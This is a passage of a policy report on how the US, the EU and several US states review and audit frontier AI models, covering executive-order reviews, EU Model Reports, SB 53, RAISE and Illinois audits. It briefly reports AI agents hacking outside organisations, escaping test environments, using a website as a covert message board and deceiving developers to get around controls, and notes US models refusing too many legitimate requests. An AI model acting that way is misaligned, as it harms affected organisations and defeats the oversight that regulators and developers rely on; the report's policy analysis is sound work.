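The review may set developers back less in practice. It can take less than the 30 days the order allows, and a developer can finish its own safety tests while officials do theirs, although asking for a nearly finished model leaves less room for this overlap. Losing a lead on an index also does not necessarily mean losing revenue, since many customers stay with a slightly weaker model they already know. But half of the leads were shorter than seven weeks, and a model that would have led for less than a month would never lead if the government held it for the full 30 days without holding its competitors.

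Nobody has published an estimate of the harm that the reviews prevent, so no one can say whether a month is too long. The delay seems justified for a model that can break into hospitals' computer systems, but it may not be for one that barely crosses the threshold. Developers also don't know what the threshold is, so they cannot plan around it.

### Letters and a lawsuit

On 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) sent nine questions to officials including Lutnick and Cairncross. The senators asked which standards officials apply, which laws they rely on and who makes the decisions. They also asked how a company can present evidence and appeal, and how officials distinguish a single narrow way around a model's safeguards from an unacceptable danger. Another question asked for the legal basis on which officials informally request changes to a model while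 an export control remains possible, and how they record those requests. The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The senators also worried that customers who cannot predict when Washington will cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one. They cited a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the Fable 5 shutdown, but this is weak evidence because share prices rise for many reasons. Their better example was that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate during the July attack, because American ones refused too many of its requests.

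Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Their letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), had signatories ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They also argued that Congress cannot sensibly write a law on reviewing models without seeing how the administration already does it.

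The non-profit Protect Democracy (2026) requested the framework's complete text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wants records about Gold Eagle. Its motion asks the court to order the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and its export control bureau, and the Treasury to process its requests quickly. In its supporting brief, Protect Democracy argued that this was urgent because legal protections Gold Eagle depends on were due to expire on 30 September, while Congress was still debating them.

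The clause that denies everyone an enforceable right does not defeat this lawsuit, which relies on a separate law. But even a complete victory would leave the tests and the threshold secret because, according to TechRadar, the group is asking for records that are not classified. The group could still obtain the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the rules on who gets early access, which smaller developers need most.

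The administration had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and does not appear to have published it since.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This group is much broader than the companies officials briefed in August.

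The force has 120 days to report to the president. If that period began on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The period may have begun later, because in early November the White House statement carried by La Nación still described the force's formal creation as news.

The Super Intelligence Force's report should cover standards for advanced models, cybersecurity, civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The standards matter most for release reviews because they could supply what Ball found missing. Under the reported charter, the force will submit its findings to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is unclear whether the public will also see them, and the White House has not released detailed information about the force.

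So far Clayton has talked mostly about what happens after something goes wrong. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he holds developers responsible for what their agents do and makes incident reporting a central priority. The task force is considering whether to require such reports. At its first meeting it set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, none of which has the review of unreleased models as its named subject. The president's science advisers, led by David Sacks, will study the risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

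Compulsory incident reports would let reviewers compare their predictions about a model with what it later did. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. She has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put a civilian body in charge of overseeing advanced models. In August she told Fortune that such work should happen where it "can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security agencies. The director of national intelligence now leads the force, and the director of the NSA still decides which models the order covers.

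## The European Union's confidential safety reports

The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models are public, but hardly anyone can read the evidence that developers submit under them. Developers send it to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission whose officials must keep it confidential. The Office does not approve models before release. It can investigate a developer afterwards, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines.

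### What developers have to do

The EU's AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and has extra rules for those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause very large-scale harm. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The American review under Executive Order 14409 apparently covers only cyberattacks.

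Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate these models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking the models to find weaknesses. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists a duty to secure the models against hackers and physical intruders.

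These duties do not specify many details, such as how much testing is enough. The EU therefore had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025 after a process with nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Developers can sign the Code or show another way that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

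A developer that signs this chapter first writes a safety framework, which explains how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each new model, it then writes a Safety and Security Model Report, which goes to the AI Office before the model reaches the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The report must justify the developer's view that the risks are acceptable, describe conditions under which that would no longer hold, and explain how the developer decided to go ahead. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later, so people may use the model for three weeks before the Office has all the evidence.

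The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. The developer doesn't need them if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if it started looking early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do this work, but a developer may also find that nobody suitable accepts because it offers evaluators little time or poor access.

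Serious incidents have fixed reporting deadlines. According to BCLP, these are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Unlike the American framework, the EU rules cover open models. Some open models are exempt from part of the paperwork, but those with systemic risk are not, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The main gap is that the Commission cannot enforce the rules for models released before August 2025 until August 2027.

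### One office reads everything

| | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text | A summary, where needed |
| Model Report | The full text, except what national security law requires the developer to remove | A summary, where needed |
| Serious-incident report | The full report | Whatever the developer or the press discloses |
| Reply to a Commission request | The full reply | Whatever the developer or the Commission discloses |

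The Code requires developers to publish summaries of their safety reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they needn't publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. The developer makes these judgements first, and readers who haven't seen the full report can't easily dispute them.

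A framework published in full, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, can show the public how the company intends to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, but not whether it decided well about any particular model.

Officials cannot publish a Model Report themselves. According to *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the AI Office must apply Article 78 of the Act, which protects confidential material, to information it receives under the safety chapter. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions trade secrets and intellectual property, as well as public and national security.

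A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls Article 78 structurally unbalanced because a regulator has to show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", a standard the Act does not define, while a company can often block access just by asserting that something is a trade secret. The Act partly addresses this by requiring that confidentiality not hinder effective enforcement, so the AI Office can still read the secret and act on it. But the critique is right about everyone else. A rival's objection to publishing a dangerous test result and a developer's embarrassment about a bad one can both be classed as confidential business information, and outsiders can't tell them apart.

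### What the Commission can do after a release

The Commission can begin by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

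The Commission can then ask a developer to meet its obligations or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page.

A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission can also fine developers for misleading answers, or for denying it access to a model it wants to evaluate. In each case, it has to show intent or negligence.

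The two ceilings, 3% of annual turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a large company, 3% is about eleven days of turnover, so one that expected to earn more than that by skipping proper tests could pay the maximum fine and still profit. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is a year and a half of turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

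The power to request a withdrawal is probably the stronger deterrent, because withdrawing a model from a market of the EU's size would cost a large developer far more than eleven days' turnover. But a withdrawal comes too late for a model with downloadable weights. Although the EU requires a safety report for such a model, the Office has no power to approve a release, so it may finish reading the report after thousands of people have the files.

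The process is much fairer to developers than the American suspension of Fable 5, in which Anthropic had 90 minutes and a letter without specific details. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond before it imposes a fine. The developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A fair procedure takes longer, however, and starting with a request for documents may be too slow for officials who believe that a model is about to help someone attack a hospital.

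### Who signed

Arab48 reports that the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter in July 2025. It objected to other parts of the Code, especially the copyright rules, as overreach that would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all that month. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act.

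He had a point. Article 55, for example, requires evaluation but not independent evaluators, and the Code requires both. One can reply that a law this general needs details from somewhere, and that the industry already knew much of the detail. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes through the safety measures in the Code's third draft and collects relevant passages from leading companies' public documents. These passages don't prove that the companies did what they wrote, but they make it harder to argue that the measures were unfamiliar to the industry.

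Refusing to sign the Code also gives Meta only limited freedom, because the Act still applies. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a European standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". CSET slightly overstates the advantage of signing when it says that regulators will presume that signatories comply. The article reserves that formal presumption for developers that follow European harmonised standards. By signing, a developer mainly learns in advance what the Commission will look for, and American companies have wanted the same advance notice from the White House since June.

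### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Euractiv that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some.

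More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright and training data. Arab48 later reported that more than 30 companies had sent replies about safety and security, perhaps because it had merged the two sets of requests.

Reports differ on the date. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv reported the story on 26 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which fits better, and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU.

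It is unclear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring one. But Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv explains that a company can be fined for not responding only after the Commission has asked a second time. A developer could probably have stayed silent for a while without being fined, but it might have antagonized a regulator that can ask for its models to be withdrawn.

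In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, said the AI Office had found the documents that the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The August requests covered the same subjects, so she may have been confirming who had received them rather than announcing new ones.

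The Commission went further in November, asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) reports this in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

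Nobody appears to have reported a fine, a withdrawal or a formal evaluation of a model under the Act by early December. The requests have still made misleading answers punishable, which voluntary testing could not do. The Commission can fine OpenAI 3% of its turnover for misleading it about an incident, whereas OpenAI risks losing the trust of UK AISI or CAISI if it misleads them.

### What counts as serious

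OpenAI and Anthropic reported their summer hacking incidents the way companies should. Both told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Confidential reporting did not work as well for another incident. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI had also not reported an earlier case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an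 improvised message board.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. It notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how grave an incident has to be, so OpenAI may not have broken the law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

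The developer first decides whether an incident is serious, and the Office can question that decision only if it hears about the incident. It needed outside researchers to learn of the RubyGems incident. If developers had to send a one-line notice of every escape from a test environment, followed by a full report on the serious ones, the Office could judge for itself which were serious, though it would also receive many trivial notices.

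A more basic dispute is whether the Act covers such escapes. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt that the rules apply to the summer incidents. In a Commission official's view, the rules can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

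Article 55 supports the Commission's position by requiring developers to deal with risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. But that duty applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model still in testing may not yet meet that definition. If the specialists are right, a company could use a very dangerous model internally for months without having to send the Office a report on it. OpenAI might not have to submit a Model Report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release in October.

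### How much one reader can catch

Civil society groups mostly accept the design but want the Commission to enforce it more forcefully. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

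Their second request matters more, because even a careful reader can miss many flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all flawed Model Reports contain a mistake that a good reader can find, and the other half rest on test results that are wrong in ways only a new test would reveal. If the Office spots 80% of the mistakes in the text, it catches 40% of flawed reports by reading alone. If it also retests one model in five, and a retest reveals a hidden problem 80% of the time, the total rises to 48%. To catch 70%, as the reviewers in the first worked example do, it would have to retest three models in four.

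Retesting takes specialists, computing power and access to the model. The law gives the Office access, which METR and CAISI cannot count on. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes the Scientific Panel as support for the Office. But advisers do not replace staff who can spend weeks with a model, and the Office is likely to have far fewer people reviewing a report than the developer has writing it.

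The AI Office has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which can help it find problems that it would miss by reading a Model Report. An employee who knows that a developer left a bad result out of the report can tell the Office where to look, and this could be more useful than a month of retesting.

The Office's independence is harder to judge. It reports on both enforcement and innovation work, and it is part of a Commission that wants Europe to depend less on American technology. An American developer could suspect that officials will be stricter with it than with Mistral. Europeans could suspect the opposite, because the Commission may not want to quarrel with America's largest AI companies while it is asking the US government to join a global agreement on AI.

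Under the Act, a developer that thinks a fine is unfair can take the Commission to court. Someone who thinks the Office was too lenient can use its complaint tool, but has to explain what was wrong with the decision without having read the report the Office relied on.

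## State laws, independent audits and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. All three require a large developer to publish the rules it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous, follow those rules, and report certain accidents to the state. From 2028, Illinois will also require it to hire an outside auditor. None of the laws lets officials approve or block a release.

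Reviewing a company's process avoids several problems of reviewing each model. An understaffed office can't delay a launch, and an official who dislikes a company can't block its release. One check also covers every model that goes through the same process. But a company can follow its process faithfully and still release a dangerous model because its tests missed something or its rules were lax, and the state may learn of the danger no sooner than everyone else.

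### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model whose training, including later adjustments, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act, as adopted, presumed systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They would not apply to a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold little.

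GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include how the developer sets danger thresholds, considers test results in release decisions, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

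With each new model, the developer publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. The developer can include this in the system card, which usually describes a model's tests and safeguards. The report may come out at the same time as the model, which gives readers no time to object before release.

The framework and the assessments cover only catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

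Every three months the developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If the developer has assessed this risk for a model that never reaches the market, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, California is entitled to a report on it, while the EU may not be.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds and the same ten subjects, though a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them. Every large developer must also register with a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first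 violation and $30 million for each later one, and that an amendment cut both maximums by 90%. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
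| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
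| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

A developer can incur these penalties by failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The sums are small, since $1 million is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large. The EU could fine the same company at least €15 million.

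Making the framework binding also has the awkward effect that cautious lawyers will advise developers to promise less. The laws set the subjects that a framework must cover but not how strict it has to be, and the attorney general can enforce a promise to halt training under precise conditions far more easily than a promise to "consider appropriate measures".

### What the state hears and the public does not

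All three laws let a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But neither California nor New York requires it to routinely show anyone the unredacted text, whereas the EU's AI Office reads nearly everything.

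The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A developer must report a theft of weights, or a loss of control, that kills or injures someone. It must also report harm from an actual catastrophe. Finally, it must report when a model deceives it to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

A developer would therefore not have to report that a spy had copied a leading model's weights until somebody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face in July does not seem to have injured anyone, so it would probably have to be reported only if it counted as deception. A lawyer could argue either side, and the developer makes the first judgement.

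Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Instead, California will publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, and New York will start doing the same in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. There are so few leading developers that officials can hardly describe an incident usefully without letting readers guess the company, so the summaries may contain very little detail.

The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois could bring out more information. A developer may not punish an employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger. The rules do not cover talking to a journalist. If an employee in California shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous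 internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. These rules cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents, though ordinary whistleblower law still protects the rest.

### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how California should put SB 53 into practice. It starts from the dilemma that regulating a fast-changing technology too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. The state trusts companies to design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies then verify what the companies say.

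Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical first step, but they say California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two tasks are a large part of the "verify" in "trust but verify", so after a year the state has mostly built the part that relies on trust. It also has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

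Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the answers. One now works at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives the incident reports. A third works at Transluce, which is one of the four evaluators with access to OpenAI's internal systems and would benefit if evaluators had a bigger role. Their recommendations are still hard to disagree with, because outsiders can check so little today.

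### Illinois adds an auditor

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The Illinois law's main duties copy California's. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers put the three states at roughly 40% of the American AI market, which is too much for a large developer to abandon.

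The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. A large developer must hire an independent third party for an audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who know frontier model safety.

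The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require that they be read on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, which must explain the auditor's method and list the staff involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

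The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The act limits the audit to its section on frameworks, release reports and related disclosures. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the act's obligations. The duty to report incidents and the whistleblower rules fall outside that section, but an auditor could still ask whether a company followed the part of its framework that deals with incidents.

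*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a weak framework could therefore get a perfect report, while a developer with a more ambitious framework could get a bad one for falling slightly short of it.

One improvement on California is that the auditor checks whether redactions are necessary, so someone outside the company can compare the full documents with the published ones. But the developer also redacts the audit report, and the officials who enforce the law also get the redacted version. The developer could therefore remove an auditor's objection to a redaction. METR avoided this problem by negotiating the right to say publicly that it disagreed with Anthropic's redactions.

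### California vets auditors but requires no audit

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills about the people who assess AI systems. The first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how it will designate expert assessors, called independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

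| | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes | No |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer, which can choose one that the state has designated |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | The developer may pay market rates, whatever the result |
| What access does the auditor get? | Everything reasonably necessary to check compliance | Whatever the two sides agree |
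| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria, but not necessarily any audit |
| Who disciplines a bad auditor? | The law names nobody | The agency can suspend or end its designation |

The agency's procedures must address several grounds for suspension, including false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Designated assessors must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. These powers are useful, but an assessor that loses its designation can apparently keep auditing, because the bill doesn't require anyone to use a designated one.

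The second bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registry could help the state deal with bad auditors, but it does not determine who hires or pays an auditor. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The agency expected the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

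Illinois requires audits but has nobody to vet the auditors. A developer could address this by choosing an assessor designated by California, which will vet auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois could make that choice mandatory with a short amendment.

### What an auditor would need

The best-known argument about access is Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which compares what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends requests to a model and reads the answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations, so the auditor can mount stronger attacks or train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's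 own test results.

The Illinois law seems to guarantee mainly the last kind. An auditor checking compliance needs documents, but a developer could argue that access to the model itself is not "reasonably necessary". That would be a poor reading of the law. If a framework promises filters that reliably block requests for help with weapons, an auditor who can read about the filters but can't test them can't confirm that they work.

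An auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that makes sense in accounting, where long-established rules define an error. But common standards for auditing frontier developers don't exist yet, and there is no meaningful pool of qualified auditors, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology critique of a plan by OpenAI.

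Readers of an audit need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Financial auditors distinguish between reasonable assurance, where they have gathered enough evidence to state that the accounts are right, and limited assurance, where they have noticed nothing wrong. Illinois requires auditors to assess whether a developer has "substantially complied" but doesn't specify how sure they must be. Brundage's 2026 paper on auditing AI developers proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

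The amount of checking makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer broke its own rules in 5% of several thousand recorded safety checks, and an auditor examines 20 of them at random. The chance that all 20 look fine is 0.95^20, or 36%. In general, if a share b of the records contain a breach, the number n that an auditor has to examine for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

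n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − b).

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, an auditor must check 59 records if the breach rate is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. These numbers hold only if the auditor has the complete list and chooses from it at random. If the company picks the records, even 299 clean ones may tell the auditor nothing about the rest. Major releases are the decisions that matter most, and a developer makes few of them in a year, so an auditor can and should examine every one instead of sampling.

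### When the company pays

The usual objection to companies paying their own auditors is that the auditors will be lenient to keep the contract, and the public will then trust the companies more than it should. Khan makes this objection to OpenAI's plan, which, like the Illinois law, has developers hire and pay their own auditors. The problem could be worse in AI than in accounting. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so an auditor that displeases one risks losing about a fifth of the market.

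Auditors can depend on developers for computing resources as well as money. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. There is no sign that this influenced METR's conclusions. But few non-profits could have paid for that much computing, and under SB 315 such credits would presumably count as ordinary compensation.

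The two standard remedies Khan mentions are rotating auditors and having someone other than the company select them. Rotation does little if only three or four firms are qualified, because each will soon return to the same client. Independent selection looks more promising. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

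She also asks why the work should go to private firms. Private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for a government to handle, but a government could easily assess a few developers. Its assessors would not depend on a client for income and would have better access to secret evidence about weapons and cyberattacks. But politicians can silence an auditor who answers to them, as the White House reportedly did with CAISI. A private auditor assigned by the state, with a guaranteed right to publish, would be fairly well protected from both commercial and political pressure.

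As another safeguard, SB 813 limits the legal weight of a clean audit. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, the court can consider the audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case. A developer therefore gains less from paying for a lenient audit than it would if passing gave it immunity.

Even with these remedies, an honest audit can create false assurance, because "substantially complied" means only that a company mostly followed the law and its own rules. Audits are also annual, while leading models have kept their lead for a median of about seven weeks, so an audit will often describe how a company handled models that its customers have already replaced.

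### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

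The White House accord resembles the Illinois audit requirement, but no attorney general enforces it. A company that never hired an auditor would break a promise to the president, which could have serious consequences, but only while he cares about it. Meta signed the accord but refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, saying it went too far, which suggests that the accord's obligation is light.

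The accord could still do some good by getting companies to hire auditors before 2028, but it is unlikely to replace the audit Illinois requires. The state lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own act only if that document requires independent audits at least roughly as strict, and the accord imposes no legal requirements.

### A test that cannot block a release

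In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Khan reports that it includes incident reporting and implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times the center's current budget. She thinks the main difficulties would be hiring experts, whom companies can pay more, and building classified computing facilities.

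OpenAI's plan, which Khan goes through provision by provision, came out in the same week. It would turn the main duties of the three state laws, including the annual audit, into federal law and stop states from regulating the same risks. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI would test the models and recommend safeguards, and developers would publish the findings and their responses.

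However, CAISI could not block a release. If it missed the legal deadline for finishing a test, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

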